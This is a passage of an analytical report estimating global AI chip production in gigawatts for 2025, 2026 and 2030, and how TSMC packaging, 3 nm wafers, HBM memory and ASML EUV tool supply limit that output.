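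| H100-equivalents sold | 3.3 million | 9.7 million | 2.96× |

Designers sold about 50% more chips, and the average chip drew 39% more power, so total power doubled. Computing capacity per watt also rose 45%, so total computing capacity nearly tripled. Using Amazon's later count changes the growth rates for chips sold, power per chip and computing per watt by less than ten percentage points each.

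The gain per watt came mostly from replacing older chips. Hopper chips made up three-quarters of Nvidia's output in watts in 2024, but by the third quarter of 2025 Blackwell chips made up 92%. Google made an even sharper change when it replaced the TPU v5e, which provides about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, with the v6e, which provides 2.4 million.

Computing per watt improves in steps, as each new generation of chips takes over, so a fixed ratio can't convert growth in computing capacity into growth in gigawatts. Rubin does about twice as much computing per watt as the B300, so it will probably widen the gap between the two growth rates again.

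### Output in 2026

The growth in computing capacity gives a rough estimate of output in 2026. If the capacity sold is 2.5 times that of 2025, and computing per watt rises 45%, as it did in 2025, output is about 13 GW at chip level. If computing per watt rises only 10%, output is 17 GW. A small gain is plausible this year because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, and the B300, which had been replacing the B200, does slightly less computing per watt.

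Spending growth suggests a figure near the lower end. *Epoch AI's Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies had been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year and expected similar growth in 2026. At 2025 prices per watt, 70% more spending would buy about 13 GW. The companies may get less than that, because newer chips tend to cost more per watt.

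Google's TPU output has grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, equal to two million H100s. The January table has 781,000 TPUs for the same quarter of 2025, equal to 0.8 million H100s. The number of chips hardly changed, but their total computing capacity was 2.5 times as high. If the 2026 chips averaged the 960 W of a TPU v7, they came to about 0.77 GW, up from 0.33 GW a year earlier and nearly as much as Google's output for the first nine months of 2025.

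Broadcom's revenue is consistent with this. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, the company earned $16.7 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth. Those figures don't measure TPU sales alone, because they include networking chips and processors for other customers.

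A count of chips gives a rough ceiling. The consultancy Deloitte puts 2026 sales of generative-AI chips at under 20 million. The average chip sold in 2025 was rated at a little over 700 W, so 20 million such chips would total about 14.5 GW. If the average is now 900 W, which is possible because the B300 and the TPU v7 have replaced smaller chips, the total would be 18 GW. The estimate of 13 to 17 GW is compatible with this count, provided the average chip's rating has risen since 2025.

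Chips totaling 13 to 17 GW need roughly 30 to 40 GW of facility power. The lower end allows for newer racks, which need less than the usual 2.5 watts of facility power per watt of chips.

### Testing the 20 GW claim

When Elon Musk put world output at about 20 GW a year in March 2026, the latest full year was 2025. The three ways of counting power give very different results for that year:

| Power counted | World output in 2025 | Musk's 20 GW divided by it |
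|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 7.5 GW | 2.7 |
| IT equipment (× 1.74) | 13 GW | 1.5 |
| Facility (× 2.5) | 19 GW | 1.1 |

Musk's number is a good estimate of the facility power needed for a year's chips, but it is far too high for the chips alone. Even if the world made 8 GW of chips in 2025, it would be 2.5 times too high. Musk most likely meant facility power, given the close match, but the match doesn't prove it.

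By March 2026, 20 GW a year was already slightly below the current rate. Sales in the last quarter of 2025, including Amazon's later count, came to about 2.3 GW of chips. That is a yearly pace of 9 GW for the chips alone, or 23 GW at facility level. For 2026 as a whole, 20 GW is probably too low by a third or more.

Forecasts for two AI companies also suggest that output has moved well past 20 GW a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 GW. Some forecasters expected each to reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would add about 7 to 9 GW in total. If world output stayed at 20 GW a year, the two companies would need 35 to 45% of all new chips, although they probably used only 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If output were 30 to 40 GW, they would need about 17 to 30%.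 This is weak evidence, because some of the new capacity will run on chips sold in 2025.

Musk's comparison of Terafab with the rest of the world also depends on whether the figures cover the whole facility or only the chips. If his terawatt and his 20 GW both measure facility power, the planned factory would make 50 times the world's 2025 output, or 25 to 33 times the 2026 output. If the terawatt covers only the chips, the matching world figures are 7.5 GW for 2025 and 13 to 17 GW for 2026, so the factory would make about 130 times the 2025 output, or 60 to 77 times the 2026 output.

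### China's share

Chinese designers sold about 0.55 GW of AI chips in 2025, or 7% of the world total in watts. Nearly all of that came from Huawei. The Commerce Department's much lower count of Huawei's chips would put the Chinese share under 3%.

China also buys chips from abroad. In 2025 Nvidia sold about 530,000 H20s, the downgraded model it made for China. These add 0.2 GW and bring China's share of that year's chips to about 10%. The share was about 15% in 2024, because Nvidia sold nearly a million H20s that year and the world total was half that of 2025. US export controls ended most H20 sales after April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated chip speed. These shares leave out any other Nvidia chips that reached China unofficially.

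China's share of the 2025 chips was only about 5% by computing capacity, because both the H20 and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than current Nvidia models. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. That longer period includes most of 2023, when Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which matches the H100 in 8-bit computing.

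Chinese designers planned to expand quickly in 2026. Cambricon aimed for 500,000 chips, more than four times its 2025 sales. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs from about 300,000, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. If both companies meet their targets and Cambricon's chips draw 500 W each, the two product lines would total 0.7 to 1.1 GW, or 4 to 7% of world output of around 15 GW. China's share of production might therefore only hold steady, even if Huawei doubles its output.

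## How many gigawatts a year could today's factories make?

TSMC's packaging lines can supply about 14 GW of the AI chips sold in 2026, counting only the chips' rated power. By the end of the year, they should be running at 20 to 22 GW a year. These estimates are based on the supply of parts, so they provide a check on the 13 to 17 GW estimated from spending and chip counts. Moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI chips might add 2 GW within a year or so. Converting all of the world's leading-edge logic and memory production to AI chips would allow 45 to 70 GW a year, but would leave almost no chips for new phones, PCs or ordinary servers.

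### What goes into one gigawatt

Dylan Patel estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that one gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. He runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and gave these figures to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026.

He didn't explain how he reached these numbers, but the size of the chip allows a rough check on the 3 nm figure. The machines that print advanced chips expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, which limits a die to 858 square millimeters. About 60 dies of that size fit on a 12-inch wafer. A Rubin package holds two dies close to the limit, so a flawless wafer would supply about 30 Rubins. Epoch AI puts yields at 50 to 85% for advanced processes, which leaves 15 to 25 Rubins per wafer.

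A gigawatt of facility power can run 174,000 to 230,000 Rubins. Their processor dies need 7,000 to 15,000 wafers, a small part of the 55,000 in the recipe. A gigawatt of IT power can run more Rubins, about 330,000 on Nvidia's lower power setting, but their dies still need at most 22,000 wafers.

Other chips in the data center account for some of the difference. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, lists several that use 3 nm wafers: the Vera processor that serves each pair of Rubins, the switches within and between racks, and the signal processors for optical links. But to account for the whole difference, these chips would have to use more 3 nm silicon than the Rubins themselves, which seems like a lot for parts that draw about a quarter of a rack's power. Poor yields in Rubin's first year may explain some of the rest.

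A second SemiAnalysis figure is easier to reconcile with Dylan Patel's recipe. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 109,000 of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones could instead make about 700,000 Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, the recipe's 55,000 wafers would make 350,000 Rubins. That is far more than a gigawatt of facility power can run, but close to the 330,000 that a gigawatt of IT power can run. Patel therefore probably meant IT power, and the table converts his recipe on that assumption.

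| Power counted | 3 nm wafers per GW | 5 nm wafers per GW | DRAM wafers per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 86,000 | 9,000 | 265,000 |
| IT equipment (the recipe) | 55,000 | 6,000 | 170,000 |
| Facility, PUE of 1.2 | 46,000 | 5,000 | 142,000 |
| Facility, PUE of 1.4 | 39,000 | 4,000 | 121,000 |

If he meant facility power after all, a gigawatt of chips alone would need 20 to 40% more wafers than the top row shows.

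The recipe calls for almost three times as many DRAM wafers as logic wafers, partly because HBM needs more wafer area than ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. According to Chiam and colleagues, current HBM needs about three times as much, and HBM4, the version Rubin uses, needs nearly four times as much. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, which takes as much wafer area as about 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Each Vera processor has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, or 768 for each of its two Rubins. On these figures, HBM takes about 60% of the DRAM wafers and ordinary memory the other 40%.

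### What limited output in 2025

To see which part runs out first, Epoch AI compared the parts that the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025 with the world's total output of those parts. It started with each company's chip sales, then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had built but not sold, because these had also used packaging capacity and memory. For example, Nvidia wrote off inventory equivalent to 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the United States restricted their export in April 2025.

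Epoch AI then calculated how many wafers and how much memory the chips required, using the size of each die, the yields and the HBM in each package. It counted each part in the quarter when a factory made or used it, not the quarter when the designer sold the chip.

The supply side needed a different method for each part:

- **Logic:** TSMC reports its revenue from each generation of wafers. Epoch AI divided that by an estimated price per wafer and added about a tenth for other manufacturers.
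- **Packaging:** TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI took analysts' figures for the end of each year, 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025, and assumed steady growth in between.
- **HBM:** Epoch AI measured supply in dollars, based on Micron's estimates that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

The shares given earlier, over 90% for packaging and HBM but about 12% for logic, come from the first version of the study. A later version assumes, among other changes, that factories finish the logic 10 weeks before the sale instead of 16. Its shares are 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

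On either version, packaging and HBM limited output in 2025, not logic. The tighter limit shifted from packaging to HBM during the year. According to Epoch AI, the four designers took 98% of packaging capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share of packaging stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

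Nvidia caused most of that rise. The B300 has 3.6 times as much HBM as the H100, so Nvidia's memory purchases grew much faster than its chip sales. Its HBM use nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the market doubled. US export rules also cut China's HBM purchases from December 2024 onward, which left more for American designers.

Epoch AI is less confident in its quarterly HBM shares than in its annual ones, because it had to guess how much memory was in Nvidia's unsold inventory and when Nvidia bought it. Its assumptions put much of that inventory in the fourth quarter. The annual shares are close to several outside estimates. For example, the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI put it at 69%.

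### An estimate from packaging capacity

Almost every advanced AI chip sold outside China in 2025 was packaged on TSMC's CoWoS lines, so packaging can be used to estimate output in gigawatts. The first step is to find how much chip power came from each packaging wafer in 2025. The table divides that year's sales, using the later count for Amazon, by Epoch AI's wafer estimates. Amazon's wafer figure is the total minus the other three. The table omits Huawei because its chips don't use TSMC's packaging.

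| Designer | Chips sold in 2025 | CoWoS wafers | Chip power per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.83 GW | 377,000 | 12.8 kW |
| Google | 1.20 GW | 81,000 | 14.8 kW |
| Amazon | 0.55 GW | 47,000 | 11.7 kW |
| AMD | 0.40 GW | 55,000 | 7.3 kW |
| Total | 7.0 GW | 560,000 | 12.5 kW |

The average of 12.5 kW per wafer understates production, because the wafer count includes unsold chips. Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s add 0.5 GW, and the H20s packaged in 2025 add about 0.1 GW. Including them raises the average to nearly 14 kW. AMD's figure is also low partly because of unsold stock.

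Dylan Patel's list of what a gigawatt of IT power requires leaves out packaging wafers. At 14 kW per wafer, that gigawatt would also need about 46,000 of them.

Forecasts of TSMC's capacity in 2026 have risen fast. Nenni, in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, expected 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The trade publication DIGITIMES later predicted only 88,000, but in June TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gave 120,000 to 140,000. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000, the middle of that range.

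Most chips sold in 2026 went through packaging between November 2025 and October 2026. If TSMC's packaging capacity grew steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it could package about 1.09 million wafers in those November-to-October months. The table shows how many gigawatts of chips this would supply, and the results for other periods.

| Capacity counted | Wafers | Chip-level power |
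|---|---|---|
| TSMC, November 2025 to October 2026 | 1.09 million | 14 to 15 GW |
| TSMC, calendar year 2026 | 1.20 million | 15 to 17 GW |
| TSMC's pace at the end of 2026, for a full year | 1.56 million | 20 to 22 GW |
| The same pace with outside packagers | 2.22 million | 28 to 31 GW |

All four rows assume that AI chips take all the capacity and that each wafer still yields 12.5 to 14 kW of chips. If AI chips took only 87% of capacity, as in 2025, those sold in 2026 would total about 11 GW at the low end of forecasts for TSMC's expansion and about 16 GW at the high end.

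The last row adds the 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that TrendForce expects from outside companies. TSMC already sends some packaging to firms such as Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor. If these firms averaged 25,000 wafers a month over the period, they would add about 4 GW to the 2026 total. That is a guess, because their lines are new and a capacity forecast is a poor guide to how many good packages they will make.

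Rubin's rated power is 64% higher than the B300's, so it could raise the power per wafer unless each package also takes up much more of the wafer. DIGITIMES did expect Rubin to use more wafer area. The effect on 2026 should be small in any case, because Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in the first half of the year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports that almost every package already works, so better yields could add little.

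The packaging estimate of about 14 GW for 2026 falls within the 13 to 17 GW from the earlier estimates, but the two aren't fully independent because both rely on Epoch AI's sales figures for 2025. The packaging data adds separate evidence on growth, since TSMC's packaging capacity for the chips sold in 2026 was about 1.8 times its capacity for those sold in 2025. With the servers, networking and cooling, 14 GW of chips would need roughly 30 to 35 GW of facility power.

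### The shortage of 3 nm wafers

AI chips' small share of logic production in 2025 depended on the process they used. Blackwell, which made up most of Nvidia's output, uses a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, and so does Amazon's Trainium2. In 2026 the main designers moved to 3 nm at almost the same time, with Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's newer TPUs, a year after AMD. Until then, TSMC had mostly made 3 nm wafers for phones and PCs.

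Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they cover only 3 nm wafers and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centers. But they show that chip designers can no longer assume that logic wafers are plentiful.

TSMC was slow to prepare for the AI boom. The boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's yearly capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. New machines need a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab processes its wafers, and TSMC has run out of cleanroom space. Dylan Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built a data center in eight months. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years, even with its 3 nm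 lines running above their nominal capacity.

Estimates of 3 nm capacity vary by about a fifth. TrendForce reports 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) gives nearly 150,000 for the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter. Global Semi Research gives the highest estimates, 200,000 in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027.

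TSMC's revenue supports TechNode's range. The company reported revenue of $40.2 billion on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and said that 3 nm brought in 30% of its wafer revenue. If wafers made up about 85% of all revenue, as they did in late 2025, 3 nm brought in roughly $10 billion. At $20,000 per wafer, TSMC sold about 510,000 3 nm wafers in the quarter, or 170,000 a month. If the average price had risen by 5%, the monthly figure would be a little over 160,000.

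The table shows how the main capacity figures fit together. The 3 nm figure for 2024 comes from Epoch AI's revenue method.

| TSMC capacity, wafers per month | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 120,000–140,000 | 200,000 or more |
| 3 nm logic | 100,000 | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000–200,000 | up to 250,000 |
| 2 nm logic | none | just starting | about 100,000 | no figure |

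Chen (2026) reports the packaging figure for 2027 as market talk in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Equipment makers told her that their machines take at least seven to nine months to deliver. Packaging can therefore grow much faster than logic chip production, which needs a new building first.

To catch up, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget in July from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It plans to spend 70 to 80% of that on advanced processes and 10 to 20% on packaging, testing and mask making. TSMC is adding three 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting some 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm. According to TrendForce, the new Taiwanese fab should start mass production in the first half of 2027.

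TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which brings its planned investment there to $265 billion. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the new money would probably pay for four or more fabs but gave no schedule.

### Whether logic or packaging runs out first

Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that logic had become the main bottleneck and that the packaging shortage was easing. In July, Wei disagreed about packaging, telling analysts that TSMC's capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival technology from Intel because it would meet some of the demand. By September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages in all three.

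These accounts can be reconciled. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC plans its packaging around the number of 3 nm wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would be useless without dies. Wafers and packaging should therefore run short at about the same time. TrendForce's sources also expected the packaging shortfall to shrink from about 20% of demand in June to 10% by the end of the year.

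If TSMC makes about 1.9 million 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 60% go to AI, AI gets around 1.1 million. At the recipe's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, those would supply 21 GW of IT power, or about 13 GW of chips. TSMC's packaging lines can handle 15 to 17 GW in the same year, but they also have to package Blackwell, which uses 5 nm wafers and will outsell Rubin in 2026. On these numbers, TSMC would run out of packaging capacity before it ran out of 3 nm wafers for AI. But the 3 nm figure could easily be wrong by a third, which is enough to reverse the result.

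Wei also doubts that the shortage is as large as the orders suggest. Each customer honestly reports what it hopes to sell, he said, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because they can't all win the same market. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage. Wei still expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, and TSMC's results so far support him. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was on course to grow 44% in 2026.

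### The memory makers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, like TSMC, lack cleanroom space, but for a different reason. Dylan Patel explains that they stopped building fabs because memory prices were so low in 2023 that they lost money. He and his colleagues had been predicting a memory shortage since 2024, because AI models that reason at length have to keep more data in memory. Prices took about a year to respond, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. Patel expects no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028.

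In the meantime, Micron has bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to fit more production into their current sites.

Memory makers also have less reason to favor HBM than they used to. HBM once earned much higher margins than ordinary DRAM, so they moved wafers to it. Chiam and colleagues report that ordinary DRAM prices have since risen enough for its margins to match or exceed those on HBM, which the makers sold earlier under contract. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was 68%. AI chip designers would probably have to pay more for extra HBM, and the next round of price talks covers 2027.

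HBM4 is also harder to make. Nvidia wants each HBM4 data connection to run at around 11 gigabits a second, and the makers struggle to reach that speed with good yields. Chiam and colleagues say SK Hynix and Samsung are doing better than Micron.

Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that buyers want about 4.3 billion gigabytes of HBM in 2026. The B300 and the older H200 both draw about 5 W per gigabyte, so that would be enough memory for roughly 21 GW of chips. Rubin draws 8 W per gigabyte, so using some of the memory in Rubin chips would raise the total.

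This figure is well above the packaging estimate, but it measures demand, which the makers can't fully meet. Some of the memory will also sit in stock or go into chips sold in 2027. The result suggests memory supply could fall a third short of demand and still match what the packaging lines can use.

### Switching from phones and PCs

Chips for phones and PCs use the same kinds of wafers as AI chips, so factories could make more AI chips by making fewer of those. Chiam and colleagues calculated the gain separately for logic and memory. In 2026, phone makers are due to receive about 437,000 wafers of 3 nm logic. Moving a quarter of them to AI would provide dies for 700,000 more Rubins.

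They estimated that a 10% fall in sales of consumer devices would free about 1.4 billion gigabytes of DRAM. Each Rubin, with its share of server memory, needs as much wafer area as 1,900 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so this would also be enough for about 700,000 Rubins. The table extends both calculations to larger shifts.

| What moves to AI chips in 2026 | Extra Rubins | Extra chip-level power |
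|---|---|---|
| 5% of phones' 3 nm wafers | 0.1 million | 0.2 GW |
| 25% of phones' 3 nm wafers | 0.7 million | 1.6 GW |
| All of phones' 3 nm wafers | 2.8 million | 6.4 GW |
| Memory from a 10% fall in consumer devices | 0.7 million | 1.7 GW |
| Memory from a 25% fall | 1.8 million | 4.1 GW |
| Memory from a 50% fall | 3.6 million | 8.3 GW |

Every chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the logic rows and the memory rows can't be added together. A realistic shift of 1.6 or 1.7 GW would raise world output by a little over a tenth.

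The upper bound assumes that AI takes all the advanced logic wafers and all the DRAM. By Epoch AI's figures, the supply of 3 to 5 nm logic was about 3.8 million wafers in 2025, enough for 44 GW of chips at the recipe's rate. At the actual 2025 rate for AI chips, about 18 kW per logic wafer, the total would be 70 GW, but that would leave no wafers for the processors and switches around them. All the DRAM that buyers want in 2026 would be enough for about 31 million Rubins, or 72 GW.

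The bound is therefore between 45 and 70 GW of chips a year, three to five times the estimate for 2026. Making that many chips would also require two to four times as much packaging capacity as TSMC will have at the end of 2026.

Factories can't get near that bound quickly, and Dylan Patel thinks most of the easy switching has already happened. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so there is no longer a large surplus of phone and PC capacity to switch to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues add that memory makers had probably planned for a 10 to 15% fall in consumer sales, so the memory freed by a fall of that size would already be part of the expected supply.

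SemiAnalysis expects phone sales to drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, as higher memory prices push up the cost of each phone. Dylan Patel says the cuts fall mainly on cheap and mid-range models. Buyers of expensive phones are more likely to pay the higher price. The cheaper models have less memory and few use 3 nm processors, so making fewer of them frees less memory for AI chips than cutting expensive phones would, and little 3 nm capacity.

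Apple, for years the main user of 3 nm wafers, is moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm wafers for AI chips. But Dylan Patel says the 2 nm process currently suits only mobile chips, so the 2 nm lines can't help AI much yet. A designer also can't simply move an AI chip to whichever line has room, because each process needs its own version of the design. Wei says it takes about five years to choose a process, test it and reach high volume. Dylan Patel adds that no one can quickly convert a logic fab to make DRAM, or the reverse, because the two need different mixes of machines.

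Some of the freed wafers will also go to other server chips. AI agents use ordinary processors heavily, and Wei said this had revived demand for those processors in AI data centers. According to Dylan Patel, TSMC prefers to give wafers to makers of server processors because it considers their business steadier.

Factories for the older 7 nm process could make AI chips too. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this in the interview, noting that 7 nm capacity was about as large as 3 nm capacity. Dylan Patel thought it possible if buyers became desperate, but he warned that the chips would perform far worse than one would expect from their rated speeds. AI companies split large models across many chips, and with weaker chips, more data has to travel over the slow links between them. World output in gigawatts would rise, since old chips use plenty of power, but useful computing would rise much less.

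### Capacity outside TSMC

Epoch AI assumes that other companies make 5 to 15% of the world's logic wafers at 5 nm and below. In 2025 that was about 380,000 wafers, as many as the four largest AI chip designers used that year. Samsung and Intel are the main candidates to make more AI chips, though neither has much experience making them for others.

Samsung has orders for Tesla's next two processors, the AI5 and AI6, but Tesla is also having TSMC make them. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has begun supplying Nvidia's data center business as well.

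Chiam and colleagues note that chip designers have a political reason to use Intel, because the US government backs it. Intel's packaging may matter sooner than its wafers. Google and Amazon already have Intel package some of their AI chips, which leaves more of TSMC's packaging lines for other customers.

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy the machines that print the finest layers, because export controls keep ASML from selling them to China. It uses older machines to make Huawei's processor dies on a 7 nm process. Huawei sold about 0.5 GW of AI chips in 2025, some with TSMC dies. Even if SMIC made enough dies to double that, it would supply about 1 GW, or 7% of the world's estimated output in 2026.

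## How large could world output be by 2030?

The world's factories could probably make 40 to 80 GW of AI chips in 2030, up from 13 to 17 GW in 2026, counting only the chips' rated power. Running the 2030 chips would take roughly 80 to 160 GW of facility power. Dylan Patel calculated a much higher figure, 200 GW a year, from the number of EUV tools that ASML can build. These machines print a chip's finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet light. His figure is a ceiling because it assumes that every EUV tool in the world is used only to make chips for AI data centers.

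### The lithography ceiling

To print a layer, a fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and puts it in the tool, which shines light through a stencil of the circuit. The tool exposes dozens of small areas, one at a time, until it has covered the wafer. One trip through the tool is called a pass. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers, and the finest 20 need EUV.

Patel's calculation has five steps:

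1. **Passes per gigawatt.** The 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic in a gigawatt need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
2. **Passes per tool.** A tool that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year.
3. **Tools per gigawatt.** Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5.
4. **Tools by 2030.** Chipmakers had 250 to 300 in March 2026. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
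5. **The ceiling.** Dividing 700 tools by 3.5 gives 200 GW a year.

The tools aren't used up, so the same 3.5 can supply another gigawatt of chips the next year.

The wafer counts most likely refer to IT power, so the ceiling does too. That makes the ceiling about 130 GW of chips alone, or 240 to 280 GW at facility level, with each gigawatt of chips alone occupying about 5.5 tools. If the counts refer to facility power instead, the ceiling is only 90 to 110 GW of chips.

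Money isn't the main obstacle. Patel puts the cost of 3.5 lithography tools at $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for a gigawatt of data center capacity. AI companies could pay far more for the tools if that led to more being made.

### How fast the tools work

According to Evertiq (2026), ASML told Reuters that customers can process 220 wafers an hour on each machine, nearly three times the earlier figure of 75. At that speed the ceiling would be almost 600 GW. Patel doesn't explain the difference, though he mentions that early EUV tools were slower. Layers that need more light also take longer to expose.

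World wafer production supports the lower speed of 75 wafers an hour. Factories made about 3.8 million wafers of 3 to 5 nm logic in 2025, which need at most 76 million passes at 20 each. The estimates of memory demand for 2026 imply about 16 million DRAM wafers, and Patel's total leaves about five passes for each, or 80 million, which brings the sum to 156 million. At 75 wafers an hour, 250 to 300 tools can make 150 to 180 million passes a year. At 220 an hour, they could make 430 to 520 million, about three times the number needed. This check is rough, because some other chips use EUV and many DRAM wafers have fewer than five EUV layers, but it suggests that 75 is a fair average for tools in use.

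Newer tools will raise the average output per tool. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told investors that the 30% more tools planned for 2027 will provide about 45% more wafer capacity, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so each 2027 tool would be about 12% more productive than the average 2026 tool. Chipmakers are also buying upgrades for the tools they have. ASML (2026) said in an interview about its results that many of these upgrades are mostly software, so installing them takes little machine time and raises output immediately.

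A larger gain depends on brighter light. The tool makes its light by hitting tiny drops of tin with a laser, and ASML has raised the power from 600 to 1,000 watts in tests. It expects the extra power to bring the rated speed to 330 wafers an hour by 2030. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) gives an eventual speed of 400 to 500 wafers an hour. But ASML told heise online that the tests were a research milestone, not a commercial one (*EUV Lithography*). Other parts of the machine have to withstand the extra power and move the masks faster.

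Most of the tools working in 2030 will be older than that light source. It seems reasonable to assume a fleet about 25% faster than today's, which would cut the number of tools needed per gigawatt from 3.5 to 2.8.

### More layers on each wafer

Newer chips need more EUV passes, which cancels some of that gain. ASML says the latest memory generations use more EUV because one EUV exposure can replace several on older machines. This saves memory makers money but occupies more EUV tools. ASML also reports that logic chips need increasing amounts of lithography.

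If a logic wafer needs 25 EUV passes instead of 20 by 2030, and a DRAM wafer seven instead of five, a gigawatt of AI chips would take about 2.6 million passes, 30% more than in Patel's calculation. Even if EUV tools were 25% faster, a gigawatt would need 3.6 of them, almost the same number as in his calculation.

The ceiling in gigawatts also depends on chip design, because EUV tools limit the area of silicon that factories can print, not how much power that silicon draws. If Rubin's successor raised rated power by 64%, as Rubin did, with no more logic or memory, each gigawatt would need about 40% fewer wafers and the ceiling would rise by 64%.

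More efficient chips wouldn't raise the ceiling in gigawatts, but they would raise the total computing power. If the chips of 2030 do twice as much 8-bit computing per watt as Rubin, 50 GW of them would equal about 380 million H100s, compared with about 13 million for the chips sold in 2025.

### How many tools ASML will build

ASML has raised its plans since Patel made his estimate. It shipped 48 EUV tools in 2025, and in April 2026 it was aiming for more than 60 that year and about 80 in 2027, according to *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) expected to make about 65 in 2026 and planned 30% more for 2027, or about 85. It was also looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would mean about 110 tools that year.

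Even 110 tools a year may not be enough. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028, and that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. In March, Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would reach only a little over 100 tools a year by the end of the decade, but ASML may now reach that level two years earlier.

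If ASML ships 110 tools in 2028 and stays at that rate, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030. But a tool shipped late in 2030 can't contribute to that year's chips. ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. The wafers then need months more to become finished chips. The number of tools in place at the end of 2029, roughly 620 to 670, is therefore a better basis for estimating 2030 output. The delay lowers the estimate slightly more than ASML's faster expansion raises it, so the result is about 650 tools instead of 700.

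These counts exclude High-NA machines, which are newer EUV tools that can print finer lines in a single exposure. Intel already uses them for some processors, but ASML earlier planned only ten for 2027.

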